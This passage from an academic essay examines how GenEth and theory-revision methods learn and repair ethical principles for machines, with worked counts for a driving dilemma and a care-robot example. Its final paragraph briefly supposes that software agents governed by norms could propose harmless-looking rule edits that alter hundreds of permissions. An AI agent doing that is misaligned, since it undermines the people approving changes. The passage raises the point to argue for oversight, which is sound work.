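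The dilemma reduces the number further. In all six cases, taking control scores −1 on autonomy and leaving the driver alone scores 1, so the autonomy differential is always 2 or −2. If no other values are possible, 625 comparisons remain, and 153 verdicts would settle all those with a clear winner under the half-weight rule. That is still about 25 times as many verdicts as GenEth had.

Convergence also depends on which cases people think of. In the six driving cases, the preferable action is sometimes worse on autonomy or speed but never worse on collision, lane-keeping or harm prevention. The verdicts therefore give no evidence about whether anything could justify a loss on those three duties. More cases of the same kind would not help, and the system could keep a wrong principle forever if nobody thought to ask about the cases that contradict it.

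### Are the verdicts correct?

Shapiro's argument assumes that every recorded fact is true, because a single false one can eliminate the correct theory. In the Ethical Turing Test, the four ethicists from outside the project agreed with GenEth about 85% of the time. Anderson and Anderson report that one of them disagreed on seven of the 28 questions.

The 85% figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, but it can serve as an example. If five ethicists were each right 85% of the time, independently of one another, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. The majority would still make about ten mistakes over the 365 verdicts needed for the equal-weights principle.

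Most of these mistakes could be detected only by judging the same comparison again. Suppose the ethicists judge each of the 365 comparisons once and get exactly one backwards. For 360 of the 365, some principle still fits all the verdicts, so no contradiction appears. In the other five, one action is better by 1 on a single duty and equal on the rest, so getting the comparison backwards means preferring an action that is worse on one duty and better on none.

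Asking more people would reduce random errors. AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* describes a study in which 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy judged the morality of drivers' decisions. Occasional slips should matter little with that many judges, but an error that comes from a shared way of thinking would remain in a group of any size. The researchers also measured each participant's ethical framework, which could help show whether verdicts depend on a philosopher's school of thought.

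### When the list of duties grows

All these guarantees assume a fixed language. Khardon states this assumption explicitly, requiring a finite vocabulary that the learner knows in advance. GenEth was designed to work without such a vocabulary, and its language changed three times during the six driving cases.

| After case | Change | Combinations | Verdicts needed if all duties count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
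| 1 and 2 | Starts with collision, lane and autonomy, from −2 to 2 | 125 | 18 |
| 3 | Adds speed and harm prevention | 3,125 | 365 |
| 4 | Widens collision and harm prevention to −4 to 4 | 10,125 | 860 |
| 5 and 6 | Widens speed to −4 to 4 | 18,225 | 1,400 |

Six verdicts increased the number of combinations nearly 146-fold. In the equal-weights example, the number of verdicts still needed grew much faster than the ethicist could supply them.

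The changes also affect the old cases. When Case 3 introduced speed and harm prevention, Cases 1 and 2 had no scores on these duties, so GenEth gave them differentials of zero. A zero means the two actions are equal on that duty, but the ethicist may never have considered whether they are. Suppose that taking control from the weaving driver in Case 2 would also have prevented some harm. The zero for harm prevention would then be false, and the recorded case would imply that a gain of 2 on lane-keeping is enough to outweigh the driver's autonomy, even though the ethicist's correct verdict had depended partly on the harm.

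Rescoring every old case whenever a duty is added would fix this. That would be quick with six cases but slow with several hundred, and ethicists might no longer know enough about an old case to rescore it. GenEth's language can also shrink, since Anderson and Anderson say its features and their ranges expand and contract to fit the current cases. Deleting a case could therefore remove a distinction that future cases would need.

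If ethicists stop adding duties and widening ranges, and have scored the old cases correctly, Shapiro's guarantee applies from the last change onwards. But nobody can tell at the time whether a change is the last. Case 6 left the language unchanged, but that doesn't show that the changes are over, because Case 2 also left it unchanged and two new duties came right after it.

A contradiction can show that the language is too poor. *Inductive Inference Machines That Can Refute Hypothesis Spaces* (Mukouchi and Arikawa, 1993) considers learners that can reject an entire space of hypotheses. In GenEth, such a rejection would be a signal to add a duty, widen a range or question a verdict. The language may still be too poor when no contradiction appears, because the cases that would expose a missing duty may not have come up.

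One could restore the guarantee by listing, before learning begins, every duty that might ever matter. The list could even be infinite, as long as a program could generate it and each case had a score on every duty relevant to it. But ethicists would then have to know in advance what GenEth was meant to help them discover. A longer list also increases the number of verdicts needed for certainty. With differentials from −2 to 2, a sixth duty would raise that number in the equal-weights example from 365 to 1,686, and seven duties, as in the eldercare robot's principle, would raise it to 7,875.

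## What counts as the smallest repair

Ethicists can ask that each correction change a principle as little as possible, even if they keep adding duties and the principle never reaches a final form. Richards and Mooney want a revised theory to resemble the original in both wording and meaning, but FORTE pursues this only by keeping its edits few and small. Even a small edit may be a large repair, because a single edit can change more than a thousand of a principle's answers.

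### Counting edits and counting answers

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Theory Revision Systems*, Wogulis and Pazzani measure the difference in wording between two theories as the smallest number of conditions that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The order of the conditions and the names of the variables do not matter. One clause can be the source of several, so copying a clause adds nothing to the count, but changing the copy does.

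Wogulis gives an example with two clauses in each theory:

- Old theory: p ← t, a, m, e; and p ← x
- New theory: p ← t, i, m, e; and p ← t, o, m, e

The way with the fewest edits is to make two copies of the longer old clause and replace one condition in each, which counts as two edits. Deleting "p ← x" adds two more, because its conclusion and its condition each count, so the distance is four. Wogulis's A3 uses this distance to choose between equally accurate repairs.

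The distance takes no account of meaning, as Wogulis shows with three definitions of a positive even number:

- A: X is greater than 0, and X is even.
- B: dividing X by 2 leaves the remainder Y, Y equals 0, and Y is not greater than X.
- C: X is less than 0, and X is even.

C is one edit from A, but no number satisfies both. B is three edits from A and accepts the same numbers as A plus zero, a difference Wogulis seems to have overlooked.

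The obvious way to measure a change in meaning is to count the cases where the old and new theories give different results. For GenEth, these are the combinations of differentials that one principle accepts and the other rejects.

### The repair after the hay bale

After three driving cases, GenEth's principle had the clauses "lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1" and "lane ≥ 1". The hay bale verdict then led to a principle that differs by two edits, and no single edit would have been enough. The autonomy clause gained the condition "harm prevention ≥ −3", and a new clause, "collision ≥ 1", was added by copying "lane ≥ 1" and replacing its condition. GenEth actually relearned the principle from scratch, but the distance between the two principles depends only on their texts.

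By this measure the repair was as small as possible, but it had side effects. The new clause accepts (1, −2, −2, 0, −4), in the usual order of collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm prevention. In this case, taking control is slightly better at preventing a collision, much worse at preventing harm to people, and worse on lane-keeping and autonomy. Leaving the driver alone was preferable under the old principle, but the two actions are equally preferable under the new one, so the car may do either. No verdict required this change, and the tie remains in GenEth's final principle after six cases.

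Some changes were unavoidable. Because GenEth's clauses contain only lower bounds, the hay bale verdict forced the principle to start accepting 12 comparisons and to stop accepting 96. Making these 108 changes and no others gives a principle that fits all four verdicts. It accepts an action if its differentials are

- at least 1 on lane; or
- at least −1 on lane and autonomy, and 0 on collision; or
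- at least −1 on lane and autonomy, and 1 on speed; or
- at least −1 on lane and autonomy, and −3 on harm prevention; or
- at least 1 on collision, 0 on lane and speed, and 4 on harm prevention.

Checking the old and new principles against all 10,125 combinations shows that GenEth changed 1,460 answers, so 1,352 of the changes were unforced. (These counts use the speed range from −2 to 2 with which GenEth began learning. Anderson and Anderson print −4 as the lower bound for speed in the resulting principle. A range from −4 to 4 would give 2,628 changes, 180 of them forced.)

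The table compares four repairs, including their answers in the later pedestrian case.

| Repair | Edits | Answers changed | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth's: add "harm prevention ≥ −3"; new clause "collision ≥ 1" | 2 | 1,460 | leave alone |
| Add "harm prevention ≥ −3"; new clause "lane ≥ −1 and harm prevention ≥ 4" | 2 | 450 | leave alone |
| Add "harm prevention ≥ −1"; new clause "lane ≥ −1 and harm prevention ≥ 2" | 2 | 1,350 | take control |
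| Only the forced changes | 7 | 108 | leave alone |

Which repair is smallest depends on whether we count edits to the wording or changed answers. GenEth's repair is one of 50 that tie for the fewest edits, with two each, while the five-clause principle changes the fewest answers. The 50 tied repairs change between 450 and 2,700 answers, so counting answers would break the tie, but the repair chosen this way would still leave the driver alone as the car approached the pedestrian.

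### Giving up a belief

Logicians have studied a similar question about beliefs. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known account in 1985. They represent what someone believes as a closed theory, one that contains everything that follows from it. "Contraction" means giving up one belief, f, without adding its opposite.

Their basic postulates say what any reasonable contraction should do. Three of them matter most here:

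- Inclusion: the contracted theory contains nothing new.
- Success: it no longer implies f, unless f is a logical truth.
- Recovery: adding f back restores everything that the original theory contained.

The other three require that the result be closed, that nothing change if f was not a belief, and that logically equivalent beliefs be treated alike. Recovery rules out drastic responses such as giving up every belief.

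The postulates still allow many contractions, but all of them have the same structure. Each contraction selects one or more of the maximal subsets of the theory that do not imply f and keeps what the selected subsets have in common.

### Why the smallest narrowing can be a bad one

Narrowing a wrong theory as little as possible seems a natural goal for a learner. Stephen Muggleton and Michael Bain proposed this, defining a minimal revision as one of the most general theories that follow from the old one and do not prove the falsehood. *On the proper definition of minimality in specialization and theory revision* (Wrobel, 1993) argues that this definition is wrong. Wrobel showed that such a revision always amounts to selecting just one of the largest subsets, and that this has three bad consequences.

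Suppose a care robot believes that Ann missed her dose and that anyone who misses a dose is likely to suffer serious harm. It concludes that Ann is likely to suffer serious harm. A nurse then discovers that Ann took the dose.

A minimal narrowing can remove the belief about the missed dose but keep the belief that Ann is likely to suffer serious harm, even though the missed dose was the only reason to expect that harm. This can happen because a closed theory is only a set of statements and does not record which ones depended on which others.

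The robot would also become what Gärdenfors called a *Besserwisser*, or know-it-all. Let f be the statement that Ann missed her dose, and let g be any other statement, such as that her sister is visiting. The old theory contains both "f or g" and "f or not g", because both follow from f. Suppose the narrowed theory leaves out "f or g". Since it is as large as it can be without implying f, adding "f or g" back would make it imply f. It must therefore already imply "if g, then f", which means the same as "f or not g". So the narrowed theory always contains at least one of the two statements. When the robot adds that f is false, it must conclude either that Ann's sister is visiting or that she is not. The same argument works for any g, so the robot ends up with an opinion on every question.

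The remaining problem is practical, because a closed theory has infinitely many members and there may be no finite list of clauses that implies them all.

Wrobel's solution is to revise the clauses that someone actually wrote down. He requires every clause in the new theory either to come from the old one or to be a narrower version of a single old clause. To stop concluding that serious harm is likely for Ann, the robot could then do one of two things:

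- keep the belief that she missed her dose, and make her an exception to the rule about missed doses; or
- keep the rule, and replace the belief about her dose with "if serious harm is likely for Ann, then she missed her dose".

The odd clause in the second option is there only to satisfy recovery. If the robot later learns that serious harm is likely for Ann after all, the clause lets it recover its belief about her dose. Wrobel admits that such clauses are largely uninteresting unless the lost conclusion returns.

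Wrobel proves that his operator gives the most general revisions his postulates allow. The operator does not decide between the two options, so his program, KRT, uses how sure people are of each statement to propose the repair that loses the least confidence. Engineers used KRT to correct rules about access to a telecommunications system.

The exceptions can be much too narrow for ethics. In the hay bale case, the smallest way to narrow the principle would be to exclude only (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), which changes one answer. The principle would still accept (−2, 0, 2, 0, −4), where leaving the driver alone is even worse. GenEth's language cannot express such a narrow exception, so the verdict removes 96 answers. The restriction to lower bounds is an advantage here because it applies the ethicist's verdict to every case in which the reasons for it are at least as strong.

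### The difficulty of finding the best repair

In *The complexity of theory revision*, Greiner (1999) studied programs that look for the most accurate theory they can reach by adding and deleting rules and conditions. He proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find that theory, even if it knows exactly how often each question will come up. Outside certain simple situations, no such algorithm can even guarantee an error within a particular polynomial factor of the lowest possible. This helps explain why FORTE and similar systems accept a local maximum.

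*Theory Revision*, from Siemens Corporate Research, describes a related result of Greiner's that when the order of a program's rules affects its answer, finding the best order is intractable even in trivial situations. An ethical code that tells a machine to follow the first rule that applies would have the same problem.

GenEth's principles are simple enough to avoid some of these problems. A program can find the repair that changes the fewest answers by checking each comparison against the new verdict, as in the hay bale example. But the repaired principle may be long and hard to read, and if the program also has to keep it short, it has to search further. With layered rules, it would also have to decide which layer to change.

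### What a good starting point saves

Theory revision should need fewer examples if the initial theory is nearly right. The University of Texas at Austin's *Theory and Knowledge Refinement* summarizes a 1995 analysis by Mooney that makes this precise for propositional rules. By the PAC standard, with error limit ε and confidence 1 − δ, an ideal revision algorithm needs on the order of

(ln(1/δ) + d ln(s₀ + d + n)) / ε

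examples, where d is the distance in edits between the initial and correct theories, s₀ is the size of the initial theory, and n is the number of observable features. Each edit involves a choice of place and feature, so the number of theories within reach grows exponentially with d, and its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to d. The size of the initial theory and the number of features appear only inside a logarithm, so a large theory with few errors is relatively cheap to correct.

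The same reasoning gives rough numbers for GenEth. If an edit means adding, deleting or replacing one condition, or adding a clause with one condition, then at most 39,160 principles are within two edits of the one GenEth had after three cases. If the correct principle is among them, verdicts on 136 random cases are enough for 95% confidence that any of these principles that fits every verdict is wrong on at most 10% of cases. A learner that considers every principle with up to three clauses needs 307 verdicts for the same guarantee.

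Two edits may be too few, though. GenEth's principle after six cases is six edits away from its principle after three, and the later principle is not guaranteed to be correct.

A learner that can ask questions may save even more. In *Theory Revision with Queries*, Goldsmith, Szörényi and colleagues (2003) call a revision algorithm efficient if the number of questions it asks grows polynomially with the number of errors but only polylogarithmically with the number of features and the size of the theory. They define the number of errors as the fewest edits needed to produce any theory equivalent to the correct one, so an unusual wording of the right rule does not count as an error.

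One theory-revision algorithm revises formulas in which each feature appears only once. It needs on the order of e log n questions, where e is the number of edits and n is the number of features. The known algorithm for learning such formulas from scratch has a bound on the order of n³. With three edits and 1,000 features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 30 questions compared with a billion.

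The logarithm arises because each question halves the set of differences to search, as in Shapiro's divide-and-query, but here the ethicist judges imaginary cases. If two patients differ in 16 ways and the robot should notify the overseer about one patient but not the other, four questions about imaginary patients who combine features of both are enough to find a difference that matters. Ethicists may find such patients hard to judge, though, and some combinations of features may be impossible.

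The results also cover only certain kinds of error. For Horn rules and formulas in which each feature appears at most once, Goldsmith and colleagues allow the algorithm to delete conditions and clauses but not add them. It could remove an irrelevant consideration from an ethical code but not add one that the code's author forgot. The hay bale repair needed additions, so this result does not cover it. A companion article, also titled *Theory Revision with Queries*, applies the same standard to formulas that join lists of conditions with "or", which is the form of GenEth's principles.

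### Whether small repairs are good in ethics

The best argument for small repairs is that people rely on the behaviour they have learned to expect from a system. A nurse who has learned when a robot will call for help should not find that a verdict about an unrelated case has changed its behaviour. Wogulis similarly argues that experts may reject a drastic change to their theory, especially if a few more examples would produce another.

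Small repairs also tend to preserve explanations. In Wogulis's example, a program that discards the expert's concepts might output the explanation that John need not repay his student loan yet because he is enrolled for 15 units and 15 is at least 12. A program that keeps them can output that he is eligible for a deferment because he is a full-time student. Preserving explanations matters even more for an ethical code, because people who disagree with a decision will want to challenge the reason for it.

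Respect for past reasoning is a good argument for keeping repairs small when people worked out the clauses themselves. If a committee has debated each clause of a code, a program should not rewrite the code to fit one new case. GenEth's principles are different because the ethicists supplied verdicts and the program chose the clauses. The first three driving verdicts settle only 1,230 of the 10,125 answers, about 12%, and the rest are the program's guesses.

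None of GenEth's 1,460 changes affected answers that followed from the ethicists' earlier verdicts, because relearning from all the cases always preserves those answers. A minimal repair would also protect guesses that the verdicts did not settle. That may be useful for predictability, but it does not show respect for the ethicists' judgment.

Protecting a principle's guesses can be dangerous. After three cases, GenEth's principle already favoured leaving the driver alone as the car approached a pedestrian. The hay bale verdict doesn't require changing that answer, so the repair that changes the fewest answers keeps it. Of the 50 repairs that take two edits, only eight favour taking control, which would save the pedestrian, and each of those eight changes at least 1,350 answers, three times the minimum among the 50.

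Part of the problem is that the count gives every answer equal weight. Wrobel's use of confidence suggests one improvement, which is to have ethicists say which clauses they are sure of. KRUST, a theory revision system by Craw and Sleeman, suggests another. As Richards and Mooney describe it, KRUST generates many possible repairs and filters them, largely by using "chestnut" examples that a human expert has picked out. Ethicists could likewise choose a few cases that every repair must get right, such as hitting a pedestrian. The program could then look for a small repair among those that pass.

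Preferring the smallest repair still assumes that the old principle is mostly right. Wogulis concedes that a theory sometimes has to be replaced entirely, as in the scientific revolutions Thomas Kuhn described. Ethics has had similar changes. A medical code from a time when doctors routinely decided for their patients would probably need rewriting around respect for autonomy, because a series of small exceptions would leave in place the assumption that doctors should decide.

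### When minimal change never reaches the truth

Some minimal-change methods fail even if every observation is true and the learner can observe forever. Suppose there are three possible rules about when a robot should notify an overseer:

- A: only when serious harm is likely
- B: only when someone has deceived the patient
- C: in either situation

The learner ranks these rules by plausibility and adopts the top one. After each observation, it moves the highest-ranked rule that fits the observation to the top. This is a very conservative form of revision because the other rules stay in the same order.

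Suppose C is correct and the learner starts with A and B ranked above it. It observes a case in which likely harm justified notifying the overseer, so it believes A. Then it observes a case in which deception justified notifying the overseer. B is the highest-ranked rule that agrees with this observation, so the learner switches to B. Another case of likely harm makes it return to A. If the two kinds of case keep alternating, the learner never believes C, even though the first two observations together rule out A and B.

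Ranking C higher does not help. If C started above A, a learner that saw only cases of harm would keep believing C even if A were correct. The same applies to B. No initial ranking lets this method find the truth in all three situations. However, a learner that remembers which kinds of case it has seen can solve the problem easily.

In 1999, the philosopher Kevin Kelly called this kind of failure "inductive amnesia" and showed that some strict forms of minimal change can learn to predict the future only if they forget the past. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets later compared several methods of belief revision as ways of finding the truth. They found that the most conservative one cannot solve every problem that some learner can solve, whereas methods that make larger changes can, if they start from a suitable ranking.

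GenEth and FORTE keep their cases and test each new theory on all of them, so their revisions take earlier cases into account. A program that learns ethical principles should likewise store the verdicts it learned from as well as the principle. If it kept only its latest principle and adjusted it slightly after each complaint, it could alternate between two wrong rules indefinitely.

Remembering everything does not completely remove the conflict, because a program that repairs a rule only by adding exceptions may get every past case right without finding the general rule. It could exempt Ann, then Ben, then Carla from the rule about missed doses and never learn that some drugs matter less than others. Wrobel recognizes that exception lists can become long, or even infinite, so KRT lets the user specify when a list is implausible and then looks for a new condition to replace it.

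Wrobel also compares his method with two methods designed to converge. Charles Ling's method replaces a faulty clause with all its specializations, which guarantees identification in the limit but brings back the problems of minimal narrowing. Shapiro's system is not designed to make minimal revisions, because later steps can restore what an earlier one removed. Wrobel's account has another gap, since a series of repairs can be larger than necessary even if each one is minimal by itself. *The role of default representations in incremental learning* addresses this gap by presenting an operator that remains minimal over a whole sequence of narrowings.

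A program that used GenEth's language and made only forced changes would eventually be right about every comparison with a clear winner, provided that the duties stayed fixed and the verdicts were true and covered enough cases. It would learn slowly, because it would keep each wrong guess until a verdict contradicted it, which is a poor way to learn when a wrong guess could injure a pedestrian.

### Repairing norms for software agents

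Researchers have used inductive logic programming to revise norms, though mostly for software rather than moral dilemmas. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, present a method for designing "virtual institutions", sets of norms that govern open computer systems. They write the norms as a logic program so that a computer can work out what follows from them.

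The designer writes use cases to describe how the institution should work, each giving a sequence of possible events and the desired outcome. If the current norms do not produce that outcome, the learning program can add new rules or revise existing ones. The designer can then repeat the process with further use cases. *Normative design using inductive learning* thus combines something like an ethicist's verdicts with an existing theory, whereas GenEth uses only the verdicts.

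The designer chooses the desired outcomes, so the method can show that the norms produce those outcomes but not that the outcomes are fair. It is also easier to say what should happen in a computer system one is designing than to settle a moral disagreement.

*Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) moves this kind of revision from the design stage to a running system. The software agents subject to the norms direct the changes, without a central designer. The learning program, XHAIL, revises the norms to resolve conflicts that arise at runtime. Morris-Martin and colleagues demonstrate the approach on an existing test scenario about a room.

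The choice of measure matters more when the governed agents direct revisions. An agent could propose changing one condition in a way that looks harmless but alters what is permitted in hundreds of situations. Anyone approving the change would need to see both the edited rule and a list of the answers that changed.
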